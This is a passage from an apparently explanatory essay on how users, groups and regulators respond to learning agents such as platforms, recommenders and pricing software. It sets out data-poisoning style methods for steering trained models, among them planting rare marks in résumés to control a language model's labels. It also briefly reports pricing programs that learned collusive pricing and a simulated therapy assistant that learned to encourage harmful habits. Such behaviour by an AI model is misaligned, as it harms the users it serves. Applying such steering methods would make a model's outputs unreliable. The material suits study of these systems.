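| 29 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.297 | 0.30 |

With a delay of 30 visits, lying no longer pays. Haghtalab and colleagues give a general rule for a user who discounts by γ. To rule out every lie that costs more than ε, the designer sets *D* to

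ln(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (1 − γ), rounded up.

For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the rule gives 36 visits. That is more than the 30 in the table because the rule allows for gains of up to 1 a visit and rounds generously.

Users can still benefit overall from lies that lose them less than ε, so the agent has to learn from answers that are slightly false. Clinch, the algorithm that Haghtalab and colleagues designed for security games, does this by keeping a lower limit on the protection each target needs. When the attacker picks a target, the algorithm raises that target's limit by slightly less than an honest answer would justify, so that a small lie cannot push the limit above the right level.

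In the platform game, a user who refuses a push rate of *x* loses 0.8 − *x*. With ε = 0.05, she can refuse only rates above 0.75. A platform that waits 53 visits would therefore end up pushing about 75 per cent of the time, and she would get 0.25 a visit. The boldest pretender described earlier, who faced a platform that reacted at once, ended up with 0.91.

A delay also interferes with the two-account test for whether the agent reacts. Suppose a user refuses often for 20 visits and then counts pushes over the next 36. An agent with a delay of 53 visits would still be acting on her behaviour from before the test for 33 of those 36 visits. She would probably conclude that it doesn't react.

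The simplest way to build a delayed agent is to run *D* copies of a learner and let each handle every *D*th round, but this can multiply the agent's regret by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this by having the agent plan a batch of varied experiments, run them all, and only then update. For a seller learning how demand depends on price, regret then grows roughly as √*T* + 1/(1 − γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. The delay adds a roughly fixed amount of regret, which matters less as the game gets longer.

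The method is much weaker against patient users. If the user in the example discounts by 0.99 instead of 0.9, the platform has to wait 543 visits, or about a year and a half at one visit a day, before the lie stops benefiting her. If her tastes change for ordinary reasons during that time, the platform won't respond to that either. The designer also has to know γ. For security games and pricing, Haghtalab and colleagues handle an unknown γ by running several copies of the method with increasingly long delays, which increases regret.

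They also assume that the user knows how the agent learns. Someone who has never heard of the delay might go on refusing for weeks, losing 0.3 per visit while the agent still learns something false. The agent also has to leave recent data unused, even though its owner already holds it. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that withholds the records, but few platforms have one.

Chen and colleagues describe their work on learning to deceive, covered earlier, as the reverse case, in which the user is more patient than the leader. When two sides understand each other, the more patient one has the advantage.

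### How speed decides who leads

As explained in the first section, the leader is whichever side keeps its behaviour fixed long enough for the other to learn it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) models a firm and a population of users that both learn. The firm can choose to lead by updating less often than the users, or to follow by updating more often.

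They use spam as an illustration. If a filter stays the same for months, spammers can work out which emails get through it, so the filter leads and the spammers follow. If the firm instead retrains the filter every few hours while the spammers revise their emails once a week, the filter will have adjusted before the spammers see their results. The spammers then lead, and it makes sense for them to send the emails that will lead the firm to train the filter most favourable to them.

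Zrnic and colleagues prove that, if one side adapts fast enough relative to the other, simple learning methods bring both to the Stackelberg outcome in which the slower side leads. They cite ride-hailing drivers who sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to register a shortage and raise fares, and then logged back on. The drivers could lead because the algorithm reacted so quickly.

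By this reasoning, the platform in our game should adjust its push rate more slowly. If it holds the rate just under 0.8 for long enough, users learn to stay and the platform keeps nearly its full Stackelberg value. If it adjusts after every visit, a user who understands this can lead by refusing. Adjusting slowly makes lying less worthwhile and also makes the agent the leader.

But leading isn't always best for the firm. Zrnic and colleagues analyse a firm that predicts an outcome from a feature people can inflate, such as a credit score. Everyone wants a high prediction. Suppose the feature's true effect is 1 and people can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. The figures below follow from the paper's formulas.

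| | People inflate by | Weight the firm gives the feature | Rise in predictions | Firm's added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People lead | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both the firm and the people are better off when people lead. People then hold back from inflating the feature, because they know that the firm would respond to more inflation by giving the feature less weight. When the firm leads, it protects itself by giving the feature very little weight, and people then inflate it as much as they can.

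The example is special because everybody inflates the feature by the same amount, and the firm's model has no constant term that could subtract that amount. Zrnic and colleagues also study logistic regression when only people who don't deserve a favourable decision inflate their features. They prove that both sides then do at least as well when people lead, and in some cases better.

The model treats the whole population as one player. A single spammer among thousands has almost no effect on a shared filter, so he can't lead it however slowly he moves. One person's refusals can matter, though, if the agent learns a separate policy for each customer. The theory also requires a large difference in speed. In the simulations of logistic regression with a limit on inflation, the slower side made 50,000 moves and the faster side made 200 updates between moves, for a total of about ten million updates,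 far more than the number of times most people will interact with a website.

### Deceiving an agent that keeps relearning

Constant retraining might protect an agent, since each new round of data can help it correct earlier mistakes. Nguyen and Sinha (2023) tested this in *Behavioral Learning in Security Games*, using simulated games between a defender and an attacker. At every step, the defender fits a model of the attacker's behaviour to all past attacks and uses it to plan its next patrol. The attacker makes up to 50 attacks per step and plans all of them ahead, weighing each attack's immediate gain against its effect on what the defender learns.

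The attacker's software starts with a guess at a good plan and simulates how the defender would learn from it and respond. It then calculates how a small change in each attack would alter every later patrol, adjusts the plan in the direction that helps the attacker most, and repeats. To run the simulation, the attacker has to assume that the defender uses a particular model. The table shows results for games with 12 targets and four steps, when the attacker assumes the simplest of three models.

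| What the defender actually uses | Attacker's average payoff per step |
|---|---|
| The model the attacker assumes | 1.03 |
| A second, more complex model | 0.41 |
| A third, still more complex model | 0.20 |
| No deception | 0.03 |

Retraining did not prevent deception, but when the defender used a model that the attacker hadn't expected, the attacker gained 60 to 85 per cent less. A designer may therefore benefit more from keeping the learning method secret than from retraining more often. When the attacker assumed the most complex model and the defender used the simplest, the attacker sometimes did worse than without deception. Nguyen and Sinha advise attackers who don't know the defender's model to assume a simple one.

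The attacker's average gain per step was smaller in games with eight steps than in games with four. The attacker gives up something at every step to deceive the defender, but late attacks have less influence because the defender has more data and fewer patrols left to plan.

The comparison with "no deception" probably overstates how much the attacker gained from deception. In that baseline, both sides play the Stackelberg solution, so the defender already knows the attacker's payoffs instead of having to learn them. Some of the attacker's gain may come from errors a learning defender would make even without being misled. A better baseline would have been an honest attacker against the same learning defender.

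### When the agent issues an ultimatum

A designer who expects users to understand the agent can also use that understanding, for example in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns 0.

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of strategies, called zero-determinant strategies, that let one player fix a relation between the two long-run payoffs. The player needs to remember only the previous round. Some of these strategies are extortionate, which means, as *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* explains, that they enforce a difference between the player's own payoff and the opponent's. For example, suppose the agent cooperates with these probabilities:

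- 11/13 if both cooperated in the previous round
- 1/2 if the agent cooperated and the user defected
- 7/26 if the agent defected and the user cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Whatever the user does, the agent's long-run gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is then three times hers.

| How often the user cooperates | User's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
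| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A user who only adapts will notice that she earns more when she cooperates more, and will drift towards full cooperation. This gives the agent 3.73 a round, more than it would earn if both always cooperated. A user who understands the strategy faces a choice that Press and Dyson compared to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. She can cooperate, which gives her 1.91 and the agent 3.73, or refuse, which gives each of them 1. Refusing lowers her payoff by 0.91 a round and the agent's by 2.73.

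Experiments with people have produced both responses. In 2014 Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski matched participants with computer programs that played either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs earned more than their human opponents, but less than the generous programs did. Many participants refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, which reduced their own earnings but reduced the program's more.

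Two years later, Zhijian Wang and colleagues found that extortion could earn more than generosity if the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once participants had learned, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones. Lutz Becks and Manfred Milinski reported in 2019 that extortion also withstood punishment better when more competitive play earned an extra reward. People who use a commercial platform know they are dealing with software and may use it for years, so their situation is closer to Wang's experiment, in which people gave in to extortion.

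The programs in the first two experiments followed fixed strategies, so refusing to cooperate could not make them more generous. Against an agent that really is committed to its strategy, the user's best reply is to cooperate in every round. She would have learned this by trial and error, and understanding the strategy only helps her learn it sooner. The same is true in the platform game if the push rate is fixed at 0.8.

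Understanding the agent helps the user more if the agent might start cooperating. If she refuses for ten rounds and the agent then switches to full cooperation, she loses about 9.1 while refusing and gains 1.09 in each later round, so she comes out ahead after nine more rounds. If the agent never switches, she loses the 9.1 and gains nothing in return. Committing to an equally greedy strategy would not help her against an agent that has already committed, because both sides can get three times the other's surplus only if there is no surplus, and each would then earn 1.

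The user's patience also matters. If she discounts future payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per round, refusing is worthwhile only if the agent gives in within seven rounds. An agent with a reputation for holding out for eight rounds would give her no reason to start refusing.

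## What users together and regulators can do

The agents in the last three sections mostly learned about one user at a time. Many services instead choose a single policy for a large pool of people, and one user can't change that policy by pretending. Suppose a platform pushes its own product on half of all visits, because too many people would leave at any higher rate. A user who values leaving at 0.2 and leaves in protest gives up the 0.5 she would get by staying. She loses 0.3 a visit, and the rate stays the same because she is one of millions of users.

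Users can get the platform to push less often by agreeing as a group to leave if it doesn't. Let *g* be the share of users who agree to stay only if the platform pushes on at most a fraction *d* of visits. If the platform exceeds this limit, those users leave and it earns 0.5(1 − *g*) a visit. If it keeps to the limit, everyone stays and it earns *d* a visit. The platform therefore earns more by keeping to the limit when *g* is more than 1 − 2*d*.

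| Push rate the group demands | Share of users needed | Gain per visit for those who stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | over 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | over 20% | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | over 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | over 80% | 0.40 |

A group needs far fewer people to win modest demands. But a member who values leaving at 0.2 and holds out for ten visits loses 3 points, and at a rate of 0.4 she needs another 30 visits to recover them. Users who never joined get the lower rate from the first day without losing any points.

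### Changing what the agent learns

Members of a boycott have to go without the service. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, study groups whose members keep using it but agree on how to alter the data they give it. Their main example is a platform that reads freelancers' résumés and tags each one with skills. Each résumé has features (its text) and a label (the skill). The members, a share α of everyone in the data, do two things:

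1. They add the same rare mark to their résumés, such as an unusual dash every 20 words.
2. They give their résumés the label they want the mark to stand for.

The platform then trains its model on résumés, a fraction α of which are altered. Because the mark appears almost only with the chosen label, the model learns to associate the two. Anyone who adds the mark is then likely to get the label.

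For an agent that always picks the most likely label in its data, the probability of success is at least

1 − [(1 − α)/α] × Δ × ξ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary data that already carries the mark, and Δ is the largest lead that any competing label has over the chosen one among those cases. Wherever the mark appears, members' data act as votes for the chosen label, and everyone else's may act as votes against it. The group fails only where ordinary data outweigh its own. When Δ is 0.5, the group needs the following shares for a 90 per cent chance of success.

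| Ordinary data already carrying the mark | Share of members needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 33% |

Real agents don't fit their data perfectly, which weakens the guarantee. Hardt and colleagues corrected their analysis of imperfect fits in a 2024 revision. The formula above is for a perfect fit, so the correction doesn't affect it.

Tests of the method used almost 30,000 real résumés and more than 2,000 training runs of a language model. When group members could change both text and label, fewer than 125 altered résumés out of 25,000 were enough to control the model's output consistently. When they could change only the text, they had to alter about a tenth of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1 and 5 per cent of the whole dataset. Even then, the model predicted the target skill but did not reliably rank it first. Groups also did better against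 models that had trained for longer.

On a shopping site, the label might be whether a customer accepts the price, which she decides herself. Suppose that one basket in a thousand contains spare shoelaces, and that a buyers' group with 0.5 per cent of the customers agrees to add shoelaces and then refuse full prices. If the shop's agent fits the formula with Δ at 0.5, it will treat at least 90 per cent of baskets with shoelaces as belonging to people who won't pay full price. The group would exploit two of the agent's five assumptions, that a user resembles similar users and that she acts alone.

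A group can also try to make an agent ignore something, such as which phone a customer uses. Members don't change their features but respond the way a typical person would if the phone were unknown. The less information the phone adds to the rest of the data, the fewer members the group needs. Members have to pool their records first because no single user knows the typical response.

### Playlists and bookshelves

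Recommenders offer an easier route, because users already build the lists the agent learns from. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulates fans who each add one new song to a playlist and choose only where to put it. It uses a recommender that the streaming service Deezer had released publicly, trained for the study on a million Spotify playlists.

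Small groups did best by adding the song right after the rarest one in the playlist. The agent has little data on what follows a rare song, so a single insertion can outweigh the rest. "Amplification" in the table is the share of other people's playlists for which the agent recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists the group controls. The last column multiplies amplification by the group's share to give the share of other people's playlists that get the recommendation.

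| Playlists the group controls | Amplification, random position | Amplification, after the rarest song | Playlists for which the song is then recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 22.8 | 0.46% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16.4 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 10.7 | 2.1% |

The first row represents about 200 playlists. If the same 200 fans don't coordinate where to place the song, they achieve nothing. Even when they do, the song reaches fewer than one playlist in 200, so its audience is small despite the amplification. Larger groups do better by placing the song just before popular songs. A group with 2 per cent of playlists would get its song recommended for about a fifth of the others.

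Other listeners lost little. Even when the group controlled more than 3 per cent of the playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the new recommendations replaced a song the listener would have wanted. However, the simulation did not include real fans or a platform that noticed the group and responded.

Groups can also help people whom the agent serves badly. In the model of Fedorova and colleagues, a recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in a table of users and items. If 90 users all like the same 10 popular books, that pattern's strength (its singular value) is √(90 × 10) = 30. If 10 other users all like the same 4 niche books, the strength is √(10 × 4), or about 6.3. A recommender that drops every pattern weaker than 10 will never learn what the second group likes, and will offer them the popular books.

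Some users in the majority can fix this by interacting with a niche book more than they otherwise would. They must do this enough to lift the pattern above the cut-off, but not so much that the recommender mistakes them for niche readers. Under the paper's conditions, recommendations improve for some users without getting worse for any. Recommendations for niche readers also improved in a test on Goodreads data, though the simulated group was very large, at 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books.

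The recommender also gains accuracy or engagement, so its owner has no reason to resist. The result is less useful for the conflicts examined here, because a group that wants fewer pushes is asking the platform to give up income and should expect it to respond.

In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 people said they had tried to influence what other users see, by interacting with content or by avoiding it.

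### Why groups fail

The non-members who enjoyed a lower push rate for nothing are free riders. Hardt and colleagues adapt a classic economic model to show when people will join anyway. Let *S* be the benefit to a member, *c* the effort of taking part, and γ the fraction of the benefit that outsiders get. Joining is worthwhile if *S* − *c* is more than γ*S*, which means

*S* > *c*/(1 − γ).

If *c* is 0.1, the group has to deliver more than 0.2 when outsiders get half the benefit, and more than 1 when they get 90 per cent. In the boycott, outsiders get the full benefit, so no benefit is large enough to make a selfish user join. The shoelace trick has the same problem, because anyone who hears about it can buy shoelaces. Campaigns of this kind therefore need members who care about the cause, or a task so small that the effort hardly matters. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner kept the task small by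 limiting each fan to one added song.

Groups of users can also undermine each other, even unintentionally, when they are changing the same model. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups planted marks in the same set of résumés. A group that succeeded nearly every time alone could see its success rate fall to about 25 per cent when the other acted too.

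Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, express the contest as a sum. Leaving out allowances for chance and for an imperfect classifier, a group wins at its mark if

α*p* − Σ α′Δ′ − α₀Δ₀ > 0.

The first term is the group's share of the data times the fraction of its members' data that carries exactly this mark. The second adds up the opposition from each rival group, and the third is the opposition from everyone else. Suppose two groups, with 1 and 0.6 per cent of the data, use the same new mark for different labels. The larger group wins by 0.4 percentage points and the smaller gets nothing. If they agree on a label, their shares add up to 1.6 points. Small groups with similar aims should therefore find each other and agree on a label before they start.

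Under the full formula, a group can be sure of little in advance. A lone group with 1 per cent of the data, a mark nobody else uses, two possible labels and a perfect classifier would need about 145,000 members for the formula to guarantee any success at all with 95 per cent confidence. The résumé experiments succeeded with fewer than 125 members, so the guarantee is extremely cautious, and organisers would learn more from a trial.

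Members also make mistakes. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that errors in the labels did more damage than other errors, and suggests that organisers may sometimes do better with a small, well-trained group than a bigger one.

*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) found that groups are also less effective at influencing an agent trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the agent and adds random noise. In the usual definition, one person can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, apart from a small allowance. With ε at 0.1, that is about 10 per cent, too little for one person faking their behaviour to steer the agent. For 50 people acting together, the limit rises to *e*⁵, a factor of about 148, so a larger group can still influence the agent.

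The most serious objection is that the agent can't distinguish a campaign by real fans from a fraudulent one. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that a famous artist, or one person with thousands of playlists, could use their method just as well. Companies that sell fake reviews already do something similar. They have no free-rider problem, because one owner controls all the accounts and keeps all the profit. If a platform defends itself by discounting sudden, coordinated changes, it will discount honest campaigns too.

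### Telling users what the agent does

Regulators can force a platform to act without recruiting anyone. Their mildest tool is disclosure, which reduces the agent's information advantage. The agent also assumes that users are myopic and answer truthfully, and both assumptions are less safe when users know what it counts.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small firms, to state the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria, explain why some matter more than others, and describe any options users have for changing them. They don't have to publish the exact weights or what they earn when a user refuses, although the earnings figure would be the most useful one to a pretender.

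New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a challenge by the National Retail Federation. With some exceptions, a shop that uses an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. European consumer law also requires online sellers to tell customers when they have personalised a price automatically.

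Neither rule requires the seller to reveal what other people pay. A shopper who sees the notice beside a price of $48 doesn't know whether her neighbour was offered $40 or $60. But she can use the notice to decide when to check the price from another account or at another shop.

Whether people act on such information seems to depend on its content. In the music experiment described earlier, participants changed how they used the buttons to suit what they had read about the algorithm. In the book experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference. The reason may be that the music participants learned which actions would affect the algorithm, while the book participants learned only that somebody had a motive. The two tasks differ in so many other ways that this is a guess, but it suggests that explaining how the agent learns would work better than a general warning.

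Disclosure also has to be accurate, unlike many of the reasons that TikTok gave for its recommendations in the research cited earlier.

### Opting out of profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. In that version, the agent doesn't have the user's type, so it loses much of its ability to treat her like similar users.

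The option of a feed without profiling helps users little if the platform keeps switching it off. In October 2025, in interim proceedings brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed and to remember their choice.

How much an opt-out helps depends on who else uses it. In the earlier example, some users value leaving at 0.2 and the rest at 0.9. If the platform can tell them apart, it pushes on 80 per cent of visits for the first group and 10 per cent for the second. If a law hid everyone's type, the platform would have to choose one rate for all users, and as before it would choose the lower rate only if the first group made up less than an eighth of them. The first group would then get 0.9 a visit instead of 0.2, but otherwise it would gain nothing.

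A voluntary opt-out is even weaker. The second group already gets the low rate and has no reason to opt out, so most people who opt out are from the first group. The platform can work this out and push on 80 per cent of visits for everyone who opted out, without looking at anyone's history. It can then tell a user's group from her opting out almost as well as it could from her profile. Making the unprofiled version the default would avoid this, because the platform could no longer infer anything about a user from her using it.

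An opt-out also doesn't stop steering based on knowledge of people in general, like that of the adversary in the self-control game, which had no information about the player. But it gives a user the comparison she needs for her own tests. Instead of writing a list beforehand, she can toss a coin each morning to choose between the profiled and the unprofiled feed.

### Banning the worst techniques

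A prohibition rules out some of the agent's actions without requiring any effort from users. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion rule covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

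The ban applies even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission explains in non-binding guidelines from February 2025 that a system may learn manipulative techniques by itself, for instance because they win approval from the people whose feedback trains it. The simulated therapy assistant that encouraged gullible users' harmful habits learned to do so this way, and a real one would probably also meet the harm condition.

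The persuasive book assistant probably wouldn't, because although it clearly changed decisions, the damage was at most an unwanted eBook. The platform game is similar, since no single visit does the user much harm.

In 2021, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius criticized the first draft of the Act because harm can build up without any single event being serious enough to cross a threshold. Lawmakers partly addressed this objection: the draft covered only physical and psychological harm, while the final Act's recitals also mention financial interests and harm that accumulates over time. Proving that harm has accumulated still requires long records, which mostly only the platform has.

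Without a threshold, though, the ban might cover a lot of ordinary advertising, and courts would have to decide case by case which persuasion is acceptable. Older European consumer law fills some of the gap by forbidding unfair commercial practices that distort an average consumer's decision to buy, even if they cause no significant harm. But it barely covers an agent that finds the unusual customers and misleads only them, unless they belong to a recognisably vulnerable group.

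### Rules on design

Some rules regulate the page rather than the agent's choices, limiting the agent's control over how much effort each option takes. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair free and informed decisions. It doesn't apply to practices already covered by EU consumer or data protection law, so it covers less than its wording suggests.

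The Commission used it in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly because the paid blue checkmark misled people about which accounts the company had verified. In the United States, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle Federal Trade Commission claims that the company had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel.

Those cases concern fixed designs that an investigator can inspect. Endless scrolling and automatic playback are more relevant to learning agents, because they let the agent choose again before the user has decided anything. Switching off automatic playback lets the deliberate part of the user, as Shirali models it, decide before every video, which gives it more chances to refuse. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scroll, automatic playback, notifications and highly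 personalised recommender broke the Digital Services Act.

The planned Digital Fairness Act would extend consumer law to deceptive interfaces, addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission consulted the public between July and October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Platforms will have no duties under the Act until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text and it comes into force.

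### Auditing an algorithm's regret

Fixed rules work poorly against an agent that invents its own tactics. Competition authorities face the same problem with pricing software. Hartline describes simulations in which sellers' programs learned to keep prices high by matching each other's moves. Nobody had programmed them to do this, so an inspector reading the code would have found no sign of it.

Hartline and his co-authors therefore propose to test the behaviour. They call a seller competitive if its swap regret shrinks towards zero. Two sellers who hold prices up fail, because either could have earned more by undercutting the other. The audit works like this:

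1. The regulator collects the seller's prices and sales, along with the probability with which the program chose each possible price in each round.
2. From the rounds in which the program happened to try a different price, the regulator estimates what that price would have earned elsewhere.
3. The regulator doesn't know what the product costs the seller. It works out the swap regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result, giving the seller the benefit of the doubt.
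4. The seller passes if its regret is at most a set limit *r* and fails if it is above 2*r*. Between the two, the test may go either way.

The number of rounds needed grows in proportion to

(*kp*/*ar*)² × ln(*k*/δ),

where *k* is the number of price levels, *p* the highest price, *a* the lowest probability with which the program tries any price, and δ the accepted risk of error. With five price levels up to 1, each tried at least 5 per cent of the time, a limit of 0.1 and a 5 per cent risk, this comes to 4.6 million rounds, up to a constant factor. A large marketplace has that much data, but a small shop doesn't.

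Step 3 can let a guilty seller through. Suppose that, given the rival's price, a share 1 − *x* of customers buy at price *x*. A seller with a cost of 0.1 would earn the most by charging 0.55, for a profit of 0.2025 per customer. If it charges 0.7, its profit falls to 0.18. But 0.7 is the most profitable price for a seller with a cost of 0.4, so a regulator who can't rule out that cost will find no regret. Hartline reports such false passes in simulations.

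The test would give perverse results if it were used unchanged on a steering agent. In the platform game, the platform pushes on 80 per cent of visits and the user always stays. The regret calculation holds her behaviour fixed, so it counts each neutral visit as a missed chance to earn 1. The platform's swap regret is therefore 0.2 a visit, and it would have to push more often to pass the test. The user would then leave, so the platform would lose its income and she would gain nothing.

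A regulator would need to apply the test to the user instead, measuring how much better off she would have been if the agent had replaced each thing it showed with the best substitute. In the platform game, replacing every push with neutral results would gain her 0.8 a visit. The audit would have to change in three ways. First, sellers' payoffs are sums of money, but the regulator would need surveys or later judgements to measure a user's, because steering may already have shaped her clicks. Second, it would have to choose which substitutes count, since no platform can be expected to show everyone the best possible item every time. Third, it would have to compare groups of users over weeks instead of swapping single rounds, because today's recommendation can change tomorrow's tastes. The Commission can already order the largest platforms to give it access to their data and algorithms, so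 agreeing on what to measure is the harder problem.

The original test fits the user's own software much better. A bidding program or shopping assistant is supposed to maximise its user's payoff, and low swap regret would show that it is hard to exploit, at least in simple games. An auditor could start with the bidding programs that advertising platforms supply to advertisers. The advertiser knows what a click is worth to her, so the auditor wouldn't have to guess that value the way the regulator guesses a seller's cost.

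### Who benefits from disclosure

People disagree most about disclosure, because it helps anyone who can use the information. In the playlist study, the method of placing a song after the rarest one requires knowing which songs are rare. A group with 1 per cent of the playlists got more than half of the amplification it would have had with full information when it could also see a tenth of the remaining data, and over 85 per cent when it used play counts collected from Spotify's website. A record company could collect the same counts and would have more money to spend on the campaign.

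An individual usually gains a little from knowing how a ranking works, while a seller or a spammer can gain something on every customer. So the more precise the disclosure, the more it favours professionals. The platform then changes what it measures. Cen and colleagues describe how this can escalate when users become careful with the "like" button, the platform starts to track how long they pause on each post, and users who find out begin to manage their scrolling too.

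This is a good argument against publishing exact weights, but a weak one against telling users which of their actions count and what the agent is optimizing for, because professionals can already find out most of that by experiment. The Digital Services Act makes roughly this division. The public gets the main parameters, and regulators and approved researchers get detailed explanations and data.

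The complaint that disclosure leaves the work to the user is harder to answer. She would have to read the terms of every service, work out a response and keep it up, even though the platform can undo her efforts with one update. Groups, consumer organisations and the user's own software can do some of this work for her, so disclosure is worth more where they exist. A ban or a default, by contrast, protects even people who have never heard of the agent.

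Cen and colleagues suggest aiming for algorithms that users have no reason to outwit, and they recommend offering users a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. They call a platform trustworthy to a degree κ if users gain nothing by behaving strategically and get at least κ on average. The first condition is not enough on its own. A platform that fixes its push rate at 0.8 and ignores every refusal meets it completely, because users can't change what the platform does by pretending, but they get only 0.2. A regulator who adopted this standard would still have to decide how large κ should be.
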